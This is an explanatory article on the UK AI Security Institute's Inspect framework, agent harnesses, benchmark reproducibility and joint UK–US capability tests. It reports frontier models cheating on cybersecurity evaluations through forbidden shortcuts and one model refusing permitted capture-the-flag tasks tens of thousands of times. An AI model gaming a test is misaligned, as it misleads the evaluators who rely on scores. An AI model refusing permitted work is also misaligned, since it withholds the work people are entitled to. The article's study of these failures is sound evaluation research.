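# The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework and the case for a standard agent harness

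## What Inspect is and what it fixes in an agent test

Inspect is open-source software for building and running tests of AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, released it in May 2024. AISI now develops it with Meridian Labs, according to *Inspect*, the front page of the documentation. A companion collection called Inspect Evals contains more than 200 ready-made tests that run on it. Some tests put questions to a model and mark the answers. Others test agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, often over many steps.

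An agent test measures a model together with the software that runs it. A language model takes in text and puts out text, and it cannot open a file or run a command itself. Other software has to send it instructions, carry out the commands it writes, return the results and end the run. If one team's software allows thirty steps and another's allows three hundred, the two teams can get different scores from the same model.

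Inspect is an evaluation framework, which is software for writing tests, running them and logging the results. A harness is everything around the model in one test: the scaffold, the tools, the environment the agent works in, the limits and the scoring. The scaffold is the part of the harness that drives the model, including its prompts, its loop, and how it handles tools and memory. Two teams can both use Inspect but have different prompts, tools and budgets, so a standard harness is a much stronger proposal than a standard framework. Supporters of a standard harness hope that other teams could repeat a result, that differences between models' scores would come from the models, and that the scores would show what each model can do.

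### The parts of a test

An Inspect test is called a task, and every task has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Agent tests usually add tools, a sandbox and limits. One example of an agent test is a capture-the-flag exercise, a security puzzle in which the player has to find a hidden string, the flag, on a computer system. Suppose a test author sets up a small web server and leaves the string "copper-lantern" in a backup folder that visitors should not be able to reach.

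The dataset is a table of samples. Each sample has an input, which is the text sent to the model, and a target. Here the input is a request to find the flag on the server, and the target is the flag. The solver produces an answer for each sample, and can be a single call to the model or a whole agent. *Agent Basics*, an older page of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, describes an agent as "merely a solver" that uses tools and calls the model along the way. Inspect doesn't require a particular scaffold, so the test's author chooses which one to use as the solver.

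Tools are functions that the model can call, such as bash() for shell commands and python() for Python code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that both need a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, because nobody knows in advance what commands a model will write. Inspect supports Docker containers without any add-on, and extensions support other systems. AISI wrote its own sandbox plugins because it found that some existing products ran Python code securely but blocked the agent from the internet or the file system. The sandbox also affects how hard the test is. If the container lacks a common network scanner, the agent has to manage without one or install it.

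*Setting Limits*, by the UK AI Security Institute, describes caps on an agent's clock time, working time (which excludes waiting), messages, turns, tokens and cost. When an agent reaches a cap, Inspect stops it and scores whatever answer exists at that point, nearly always as incorrect, instead of raising an error.

A cap on messages can give two models different numbers of turns under the same setting. A turn is one call to the model, but a message cap counts everything in the conversation, including tool results. If the cap is 30 messages and the conversation opens with two (the instructions and the task), a model that calls one tool per turn adds two messages each time and gets 14 turns. A model that calls two tools per turn adds three messages each time and hits the cap during its tenth turn.

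The scorer then grades the answer. It can compare text, use another model to grade, or run the author's own code. For the web server task, the built-in includes() scorer, which only checks whether the target appears in the submitted answer, is enough. Finally, Inspect writes a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, it holds the task, the model, the solvers and generation settings, the tokens used, and every sample's input, output and score. If someone later corrects a score, the log keeps the old value and can record the editor's name and reason.

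### One run through react()

Inspect's general-purpose agent, react(), implements the ReAct loop, a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* gives the agent's default prompts and rules. With those defaults, the web server task might go as follows.

Inspect first sends the model a system prompt, then the sample's input. The system prompt combines the author's instructions with AISI's default instructions to reason before acting and to call a tool named submit() once the model has an answer. The model replies with a few lines of reasoning and a bash() call that fetches the server's home page. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation. The model requests a backup folder mentioned in the output, but the server denies the request. Some turns later, the model finds a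 password in a configuration file, logs in and prints the folder's contents, which include the flag.

The agent has no score yet because the model still has to submit its answer. Models sometimes say they are about to call submit() and then don't. Some ReAct loops would end the run there because the reply contains no tool call, but react() sends a stock message urging the model to continue or submit. The model submits "copper-lantern", includes() finds the target in the answer, and the sample counts as correct. If the run had hit the message cap one turn earlier, it would have scored the same as a run in which the model never found the folder.

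By default, react() allows one attempt, so a wrong submission ends the run. The test's author can allow more, and AISI's capture-the-flag examples allow three. The scorer then checks each submission during the run, and after a wrong one the model can try again using everything it has learned so far. This differs from Pass@N, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of N separate runs, though a score "with three attempts" could mean either. Inspect calls these repeated runs "epochs". Each one starts fresh, and the agent isn't told that an earlier one was wrong.

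A long conversation eventually fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. By default, react() then ends the run, even if most of a large token budget is unused. To let the run continue, the author can choose truncation, which drops old messages, or compaction, which can, for instance, replace them with a summary.

### What people can still change

A task's author chooses the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, but whoever runs the task can change most of these without touching the author's code. *Tasks*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes four layers of settings, each of which overrides the ones before it: the task's own definition, changes in Python through a function called task_with(), environment variables, and the command line. From the command line, a user can change the model, the solver, the sandbox, the main limits, and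 generation settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A user needs task_with() to replace the dataset or the scorer, unless the author has made them adjustable.

AISI designed the software for this kind of variation. Its own example runs the same capture-the-flag task with a bare tool loop, then with react(), then with react() and five attempts. A new solver replaces the old one entirely, including any carefully tested prompt the author put inside it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Task Configuration*. Only steps that the author placed in a separate "setup" part still run.

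If a team says it ran a task in Inspect, readers know which samples and scoring rule it used, assuming the team kept the defaults, but they don't know which agent it used. The log provides much of that missing information if the team shares it. A user can export the settings from a log to a file and start a new run from that file.

AISI suggests starting from ReAct, which it calls the baseline for judging more complex agents. It warns that hand-tuned agents have surprising trouble beating a ReAct agent across diverse tasks. *Agent Basics* also called basic_agent(), an earlier built-in version of the ReAct loop, a sound basis for comparing models' own abilities over time and across providers. AISI gives no figures there for either claim, so they are best taken as the working experience of people who run many tests.

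The UK AI Security Institute's reference page for agents, *inspect_ai.agent*, now also includes deepagent(), a built-in agent that borrows patterns from commercial coding agents. It has a memory and a planning tool, can hand work to subagents, compacts long conversations, and retries up to three times when a content filter blocks a reply. react() does none of this by default, so a methods section that mentions only "Inspect's built-in agent" could refer to either of two quite different scaffolds.

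### Running outside agents inside Inspect

Inspect can also run agents built outside it. These include command-line coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and agents that researchers build with toolkits such as LangChain. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge*, Inspect does this by rerouting the calls each agent makes to its model.

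The bridge has two versions. The first, agent_bridge(), handles Python agents that run in the same process as Inspect. When the agent requests a model named "inspect", Inspect intercepts the request, sends it to the model under test and returns the reply. The second, sandbox_agent_bridge(), handles programs such as Claude Code that run inside the sandbox. It starts a small relay server there, and the agent sends the relay the requests it would normally send to the model company. In both cases the outside agent keeps its own prompts and loop, while Inspect supplies the samples, the scoring and the log. A researcher can therefore give react() and Claude Code the same web server to break into and score them by the same rule. The bridge also allows pairings that the companies may not offer, such as Claude Code's scaffold around a Google model.

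The bridge does change the outside agent somewhat, though. By default, it drops the agent's own settings for temperature, maximum reply length and reasoning effort. According to AISI, the agent's makers tuned those values for a different model, and they can cause bad or failed requests on the one under test. Claude Code also makes background calls to a smaller, second model, and the sandbox bridge sends those calls to the tested model unless the user maps them elsewhere. The sandbox bridge also withholds web search unless the evaluation grants it, because the search would run outside the sandbox. These defaults are sensible, and users can reverse all of them. But they make Claude Code a slightly different agent from the one a programmer installs, so a team that compares the two needs to say which settings it used.

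### Release, adoption and later changes

The UK government announced Inspect on 10 May 2024 in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), saying it would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped it could become a building block for other safety institutes and for researchers. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he also argued that AI needs coordination across borders and institutions, and that open-source software is one way to get it.

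JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and founded Meridian Labs, has said he wanted a strong technical foundation on which governments, researchers and AI companies could work together on testing. His statement appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), which also describes who uses the software. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, another testing group, has built an open-source platform on it. Other government institutions, which AISI did not name, have adopted it, and more than 240 people have contributed code.

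This is good evidence that the framework is useful, even though AISI was promoting its own product. But AISI did not report that these organisations use the same scaffold, tools or budgets, and Inspect does not require them to, so this is no evidence of a shared harness.

The Engineering Playbook is AISI's open guide to the infrastructure needed for serious testing. It covers five layers: Evaluate is the testing framework, Isolate covers safe containment, Connect manages and audits calls to model companies, Run is the platform researchers work on, and Scale provides the computing power to host the largest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

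Inspect keeps changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* starts on 21 April 2024, shortly before the public announcement, and had reached version 0.3.287 by 31 October 2026. Inspect added sandboxes in June 2024 and basic_agent() that September. Some updates can change scores even when the harness stays the same. The release of 9 October 2026 corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, and AISI warned that baselines for those tests might shift on a rerun. Three days earlier, AISI had fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever the correct answer reduced to an empty string.

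## Reproducibility: Inspect Evals and the argument for sharing a harness

The case for a standard harness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's score in an agent test depends on the harness as well as on the model.
2. When each team builds its own harness, nobody can tell whether a gap between two teams' scores comes from the models or from the harnesses.
3. When a harness is open and shared, other teams can rerun a test and check how it works.
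4. So evaluators should share a harness.

The claim about rerunning and checking is about reproducibility, which means that another team running the same test on the same model gets about the same score. Inspect Evals has tried to make this possible since 2024, so there is a record to judge the claim by. The evidence on comparability and on what each model can do comes mainly from the joint UK–US tests of 2024 and later experiments with scaffolds and budgets.

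Reproducibility alone doesn't justify a shared harness, though. Others can rerun and check a test as long as its harness is published, so ten teams could publish ten different harnesses and anyone could rerun all ten. To argue for a single harness, supporters also need to claim that separate harnesses hide the differences between models, or at least that one harness takes less work to check than ten.

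### How rarely evaluators held the scaffold fixed

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reviewed earlier published results for nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. It found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the study's nine models with the same scaffold. For the other seven, comparing several models' published scores usually meant comparing scaffolds as well. This is good evidence that the problem was common, but it doesn't show how large the resulting errors were.

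The researchers then built their own harness and used it for 21,730 runs across the nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. It supplies the tasks, scoring, cost tracking and logs, and accepts any scaffold that provides a simple Python function. For most benchmarks, they used benchmark-specific scaffolds from earlier teams, and they tried a single general-purpose scaffold on three.

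The general-purpose scaffold usually scored lower than a specialised one. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, the specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, it scored higher in 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, but Kapoor and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy substantial. They also compared two scaffolds on a web browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better with one and OpenAI models with the other. The choice of a single scaffold for every model therefore affects, to some extent, which models look good.

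### A proposal for what to fix

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, want evaluators to standardise nearly everything around the model, including how the harness calls the model, the general prompt around each task, the format of the agent's memory, the handling of tool calls, and the environment. Even small differences in these can affect the results. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict harness counts a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call.

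Benchmarks would keep their own tasks, tools and environments, provided that each environment has a fixed version and resets to the same state. Companies could still design products such as Claude Code however they like, because Zhu and colleagues treat "which model is better?" and "which product is better?" as different questions. They compare their framework to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings under the same conditions even though it doesn't reproduce real flight.

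They also want common measures of success and common categories of failure. Each version of the standard would have a number, every score would be reported with that number, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. Changes would require public discussion and evidence of an actual problem with the current version.

The fixed environments are the most convincing part. A test that uses the live web can change even when its code doesn't. BrowseComp, a test of web research, uses live search. When other researchers rebuilt it on saved copies of web pages, they found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Fixed environments are less realistic, which Zhu and colleagues accept. They compare such a test to a written exam, which can't cover everything a job involves but is the same for every candidate.

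They are less convincing on scaffolds. They recommend an existing one, smolagents, but would let researchers use others that follow the same rules for calling the model, handling tools and storing memory. They expect scores to remain directly comparable, but their own evidence casts doubt on this. They contrast one harness whose prompt has about 200 words with another whose prompt has about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. Two scaffolds could follow all three rules and still differ that much. If the prompt affects scores as much as they argue, the standard has to specify the prompt too.

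### How Inspect Evals ports a benchmark

Inspect Evals is less ambitious. It gives people shared code for running many benchmarks but, like Inspect itself, lets them change the agent. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples for Inspect, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. AISI launched it as a separate project in November 2024 with London's Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire argued that organisations had been building their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review. The collection let people use a single command to run agent benchmarks that had been slow and complicated to set up.

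Inspect Evals had "dozens" of evaluations at launch, more than 70 by July 2025 and more than 120 by May 2026. The usual figure of "over 200" counts Inspect tasks, and one evaluation can contain several. For example, Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* mentions an evaluation with one task for adversarial prompts and another for benign ones. Staff at Arcadia Impact maintained the collection at first. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, maintains it now, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the November 2026 release.

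Porting a benchmark means rewriting it to run in Inspect. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how they organised this work in the first eight months. Volunteers joined five-week groups, each with one project manager and five to ten engineers. Each contributor first wrote a plan covering the benchmark's method, its scoring and how to verify the port, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. After the contributor wrote the code, automated tests checked the tools and scorers, and people read logs to confirm that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks. Finally, contributors ran a leading model, compared its score with the published one, and had to investigate any difference of more than 5%.

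Such differences were fairly common. Papers often left out details such as the temperature setting or the exact model version, and some of the original code had bugs. A contributor whose score didn't match couldn't assume the port was at fault.

The check was also noisy. Contributors were supposed to run the whole benchmark, but often ran only a random 10–20% of it, or as much as $100 would cover. Suppose a model's true score is 50% and a contributor tests a flawless port on 100 questions. By chance alone, the result will be more than five percentage points off about a quarter of the time. On samples this small, whether the scores match is only weak evidence of whether the port is correct. Agent benchmarks are even harder to check, because they have few tasks and a model may solve none of them. When a model solved none, contributors had to read the logs for obvious faults, such as a broken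 tool.

To reduce the noise, Abbas and colleagues used a rule for deciding how often to repeat each question. They ran 100 questions ten times each and then looked for a number of repeats, K, that satisfies

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

The benefit of repeating each question depends on how two quantities compare. The first is the average variance between attempts at the same question, divided by the number of attempts. The second is the variance between the questions' average scores. If the two variances are 0.09 and 0.18, the first quantity is half the second with one attempt per question and a twelfth of it with six. Further attempts reduce the uncertainty only slightly, because most of what remains comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

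They recommend comparing two models by taking the difference between their scores on each question and calculating the uncertainty of the average difference. This removes noise caused by some questions being harder than others. They consider single runs and rankings based on averages alone unsound.

### Keeping old results usable

A port changes after people start using it, because maintainers fix bugs and datasets disappear. Inspect Evals therefore gives each task a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when people need to call the task differently.

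Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates the point with MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions. Version 4-B raised the time limit per sample to six minutes. If someone tested GPT-4o on version 3-A and GPT-5 on version 4-B, the extra time could explain some or all of GPT-5's lead. To compare the models fairly, they can rerun GPT-4o on 4-B or install 3-A and run GPT-5 on it. Both options require paying for more runs.

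By 2026 the maintainers had concluded that a single package could not hold every evaluation. Different benchmarks need different versions of the same software, so pinning a version for one could break another. Reviewing every submission thoroughly also took too much effort. On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists each new evaluation in a register that points to an exact version of its code. The existing evaluations stay in the package.

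The change makes rerunning easier, because each listed evaluation has fixed code and its own dependencies. But it weakens the checking. According to the register's Inspect Evals user guide, evaluations no longer have to meet the old quality standards to be listed. Automated checks confirm that the code exists at the stated version, and an AI reviewer looks at whether it appears runnable, matches its description and is safe. None of the listed checks requires scores to match the original benchmark's. Users will eventually see how well each evaluation meets the maintainers' standards, if the maintainers carry out their plan, but will have to decide how much that matters.

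### When a port changes the score

Porting a benchmark can change the test even when the questions and scoring rules stay the same. Researchers at LatchBio built scBench to test whether agents can analyse data on gene activity in individual cells. An outside contributor ported its 30 public tasks to Inspect Evals and, using a Claude Haiku model, compared 13 of them in the original setup and the port. Some tasks had the same result in both, but several did not.

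The contributor traced the differences to the harness. Both setups had a limit of 100, but the original counted steps and the port counted messages, which gave the model about half as many turns. The port's Python tool also reset at each call, so data loaded in one step was gone in the next. The port also cut off long tool outputs much earlier than the original, so a model could treat part of a table as the whole.

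Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 50% of all 30 tasks in the original setup and 30% in the port. The gap narrowed once the contributor ran the original agent inside Inspect. Chance may explain part of a 20-point gap on so few tasks, so the specific faults are better evidence than the totals. If a program loses its data between steps, it will fail no matter how much biology the model knows, and anyone who reran the faulty port would have reproduced those failures.

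Some changes happen outside the harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model with a different version under the same name, without notice. Resellers can also serve a compressed version of a model under its usual name. When OpenAI removed one option from its interface for two models, several scaffolds stopped working. Exact records of the code can't solve this, because the team rerunning an evaluation may no longer have access to the same model.

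### A repeatable score can be wrong

Even a perfect rerun only shows that the same procedure gives the same number. TAU-bench, which tests agents on airline customer service, came with an official scaffold that gave the model some worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for their runs when they discovered that these examples included actual test tasks, and they threw out the results. The code was public, so anyone could have checked it, but they caught the problem only when they used an AI tool to search their logs.

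AISI has found similar problems in its own tests. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives several reasons not to rely on success rates alone. An agent may fail because of a bug, a refusal or poor prompting, and two agents with the same score may behave very differently. A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results.

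In the full case study, which UK AISI published in October 2025, researchers examined 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models. Each model had attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times, using a ReAct agent in Inspect. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and nearly all of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 sent most of these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness did not limit wrong submissions, so the refusals continued until the budget ran out.

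The scorer marked these attempts as failures, just as it would for a model that had tried and got stuck. A second team with the same harness would probably have recorded a similar score. But AISI could not conclude that B4 lacked the skill to solve the tasks, because it had refused in almost a third of its attempts. The researchers think B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, though they didn't test this. They recommend that evaluators publish the results of such checks along with the scores.

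Errors can also go the other way. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the AI monitor it used to find cheating can miss cases.

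These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's score was false. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. But a scorer that only looks for the right flag doesn't check how the model got it. Another team that didn't review transcripts could rerun the test, get a similar score and overestimate the model. Asking the model can't replace this review, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

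Shared software makes this kind of review easier because every log has the same format. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs have built an open-source tool for it called Inspect Scout, which AISI offers to other evaluators along with a step-by-step method. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also wants evaluators to develop common ways to find and prevent cheating.

A common harness makes such reviews more important. When one team finds a flaw, one correction can help everyone who uses the test. Until then, an error in shared code can spread through the whole field, as Abbas and colleagues warned about their own collection. AISI can often catch cheating by combining AI monitors with human reviewers, but it expects that this may get harder as models improve.

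## Comparability: what the joint UK–US tests showed

Scores are comparable if a gap between two models comes from the models and not from the harness. Two reports published about a month apart in late 2024 allow a rough check of this, because AISI and the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested some of the same models for both. They appear in the reports as "UK AISI" and "US AISI".

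### Two joint tests in 2024

The November report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covered OpenAI's o1. Both companies gave the institutes access before release. For comparison, the institutes also ran GPT-4o, o1-preview and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used the same name for both versions of Sonnet, so the institutes labelled them "new" and "old".

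The institutes worked together on methods but ran different capability tests. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a public summary of the first exercise, calls the tests "separate but complementary". The US institute ran biology questions and two agent benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from public competitions, and MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. The UK institute ran 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private, and a collection of software and reasoning tasks. Neither institute published results on the other's capability tests, so the reports can't show whether two teams would get the same score from the same test.

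US AISI and UK AISI did share an agent design. In their technical report on Sonnet, they describe a ReAct loop that runs in a Docker container, with tools from a common list: a command line, Python, file editing, a program for taking apart compiled software, and a way to submit an answer. The prompt, tools and number of steps varied by subject. The choice of tools could greatly affect the results. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the new Sonnet scored below human experts without tools and slightly above them with Python and some biology packages.

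The reports mention Inspect only for the US institute's Cybench and MLAgentBench runs. The institute adapted both benchmarks to Inspect, fixed bugs in some Cybench challenges, dropped four of the 13 MLAgentBench tasks, and wrote much longer instructions for the other nine. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with other teams' scores on the original benchmarks.

The two institutes' cybersecurity tests ranked o1 differently. On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of tasks in at least one of ten attempts, and the best older model solved 35%. On AISI's easiest tasks, which it considers suitable for a technical person with no security background, o1 solved 79% and new Sonnet 90%. The different tasks could explain this, but so could the agents, which the institutes prepared separately, and the results don't show how much each contributed. AISI's next level up, for people with one to three years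 of experience, doesn't clarify this because the December report gives o1's score there as 46% in one place and 36% in another.

### The same models in two reports

The US institute reran the older models for the December report. The table shows average success per attempt on Cybench (Pass@1) and average scores on the eight MLAgentBench tasks for which both reports give results. The months are the dates of the reports, not of the tests.

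| Model | Cybench, November | Cybench, December | MLAgentBench, November | MLAgentBench, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Sonnet | 26.5% | 29.8% | 57.8% | 48.6% |
| Old Sonnet | 25.3% | 26.2% | 44.1% | 30.0% |
| o1 | – | 34.5% | – | 47.7% |

The Cybench scores barely changed between the two reports. In both, each model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call per message. New Sonnet gained 13 successes in 400 attempts, and o1-preview scored 25.8% both times.

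Even so, one web security task became easier. Out of ten attempts, new Sonnet's successes rose from seven to ten, old Sonnet's from four to ten, and o1-preview's from six to ten. Because three models improved together, a change to the task or the agent seems more likely than luck, but the institutes don't mention one. Old Sonnet did very slightly worse than before on the other 39 tasks combined.

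MLAgentBench scores fell much further. The scale runs from 0% for a simple starting solution to 100% for the best human result, or for the highest possible result if no human result was available. In November, an attempt ended after 60 messages or when the agent submitted its work, and the harness rejected submissions during the first third of the messages. For the December tests, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) raised the cap to 100 messages but also ended an attempt after two hours of tool use. The harness now rejected submissions until the agent had used 25 messages or 30 minutes of tool time. After submitting, the agent had to call a separate Exit tool to finish.

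The time cap may have lowered the models' scores even though they had more messages. Many of these tasks involve training a machine learning model, which can take hours. In November, the tools could in principle run for ten hours per attempt, and most attempts finished within four. An agent that ran out of time or messages without submitting anything scored 0%. But the institutes don't report how many attempts reached the new time cap, so this explanation is a guess.

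The falls were also uneven. New Sonnet dropped from 78.5% to 52.5% on an image classification task, hardly changed on one that used a small table of data, and improved on another. Old Sonnet's score for speeding up a language model fell from 46.9% to 2.8%. That task accounts for nearly two-fifths of Old Sonnet's total fall, and its November score on the task had a margin of error of 22 percentage points.

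Chance may explain part of the change, but probably not all of it. If the institutes' margins for each task are standard errors, each model's average fell by slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference. Random variation between attempts would rarely produce a fall that large. The margins are rough, however, because the November figures come from only five attempts per task.

The institutes had also adapted their agents for o1 in the meantime, and they don't make clear whether the older models ran with the adapted version on MLAgentBench. The new Sonnet model itself may have differed too, because the first report tested a version from before its October release and the second used the released version through Amazon's Bedrock service. Old Sonnet is a better check because it had the same identifier in both reports, and its score fell further than new Sonnet's.

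These numbers show how a changed harness can create a false difference between models. If someone compared new Sonnet's November score with o1's December score, new Sonnet would appear to lead by ten points. In the December tests, where both models had the same limits, it led by less than one point. Comparisons within each report are more reliable. New Sonnet beat old Sonnet by 14 points in November and by 19 in December.

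Using Inspect both times didn't prevent this. A version number like those Inspect Evals now uses would have warned readers about the new limits.

The choice of summary score mattered too, even within the December report. The average scores of o1, o1-preview and new Sonnet on MLAgentBench were almost the same, between 47.7% and 48.7%. When only the best of each model's ten attempts at each task counted, o1 scored 81.0%, o1-preview 78.3% and new Sonnet 72.5%. The institutes regarded o1 as similar to the leading older models on both measures, so the wider gap isn't strong evidence that o1 was better. But a reader who saw only the average scores would think the three models were closer than a reader who saw only the best-of-ten scores.

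### When the same agent suits one model better

Even when every model gets the same harness, it may suit some better than others, as Kapoor and colleagues found with web browsing agents. The institutes had tuned their November agents particularly for the two Sonnets. They wanted to know whether new Sonnet might be much better than existing models at tasks that could cause harm, and an agent tuned for it was less likely to miss such a jump. The tuning was sensible for a safety test, but it makes the results a poor basis for ranking Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. The institutes warned that it could produce arbitrary differences, especially where the gaps were small. Even with this tuning, new Sonnet did slightly worse on Cybench than the best older model, solving 32.5% of tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35%.

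The early version of o1 that the institutes received worked badly with their agents. It had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They found remaining problems when they ran the full tests, so they made more fixes and ran everything again. They thought a version of o1 with better tool use might score higher on many of the tests.

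AISI's software and reasoning tasks may show the effect of these faults. In one group, Bugged Tools, a model has to answer questions using tools that may be broken and notice when they are. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. o1 is the newer model from the same company, so it would be odd for it to be so much worse at reasoning about faulty tools. It also did as well as o1-preview or better on most of the other reasoning tasks.

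Chance can't explain the gap, because AISI ran about 10,000 attempts per model on these tasks and the two Sonnets' scores had moved by no more than a point since November. The low score fits the known trouble with tool calls, but AISI doesn't identify the cause. o1 may have called the tools incorrectly or been bad at spotting the bugs, and someone would need to read the transcripts to find out which.

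The Bugged Tools group had a large effect on the overall comparison. Across all 14 groups of tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, o1 averaged about five points less than o1-preview. Without Bugged Tools, the gap shrinks to less than two points, and o1 moves from about two points behind new Sonnet to slightly ahead of it.

The calculation shows only how much the ranking depended on one unexplained result. It doesn't justify dropping the test, because the 73% shows that the task itself worked, and dropping a test because a model did badly on it would be cheating. If a formatting fault caused that result, a developer could perhaps fix it in an afternoon, and the ranking would change without any change in the model's knowledge.

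AISI's preparation may have made the agent a worse fit for o1. For these tasks, AISI changed the agent after trying it on new Sonnet and GPT-4o. It fixed serious errors but didn't otherwise adjust the agent to raise scores. AISI treated the models equally in that it didn't keep improving the agent for any of them, but it hadn't used o1 when looking for faults.

A uniform budget can favour some models too. On Cybench, new Sonnet improved by less than one percentage point between 50 and 100 messages. With only a few messages, o1 did no better than the most efficient older model, but it kept solving more tasks after the others had levelled off. The size of o1's lead therefore depended on where the US institute set the message cap.

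The institutes warned in both reports that the results "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". They gave each model the same number of attempts and messages without adjusting for cost, so the results did not reflect the extra attempts a user could afford with a cheaper model. AISI tried only one type of agent on its cybersecurity tasks and thought that others might do better.

The December report adds that the error bars do not include the effect of changing the agent. For Bugged Tools, AISI gave both o1's 24% and o1-preview's 73% a margin of only two percentage points. Those margins describe how the scores might vary with a different selection of tasks. To estimate how much another prompt or a more forgiving tool parser might have raised o1's score, AISI would have had to run the models with several agents.

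### Kimi K3 in 2026

The institutes published another joint comparison on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with unnamed leading US models and with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks.

One of the two joint tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The US models averaged 76.2%, K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

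In the second test, The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven.

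The institutes limited each attempt at the network test to 100 million tokens, but they don't describe the agent's scaffold, prompts or tools, or say whether they adapted the agent to K3. They switched off the US models' system-level safeguards because refusals would have hidden what those models could do. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. This setup makes the comparison fairer as a measure of ability, although the public versions of the US models have their safeguards on.

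The way Moonshot's K3 was hosted also limited which tests the institutes could run. They estimated its overall cybersecurity ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks and covered more areas of security for the other models. They therefore gave K3's estimate a wider margin of error.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the same simulated network with the same token limit. It acknowledges that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the most that open-weight models can do, because AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. AISI wrote this before it had tested K3 in this series, but it planned to test K3 "on this same basis" once Moonshot released the weights. If the joint assessment took the same approach, K3's scores are probably somewhat low too.

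AISI also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck on the network because it lacked the security skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. A scaffold with better memory might help with the second problem. A larger token budget might also help, since AISI found in separate research that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institutes don't report how many of K3's nine incomplete attempts ran out of tokens.

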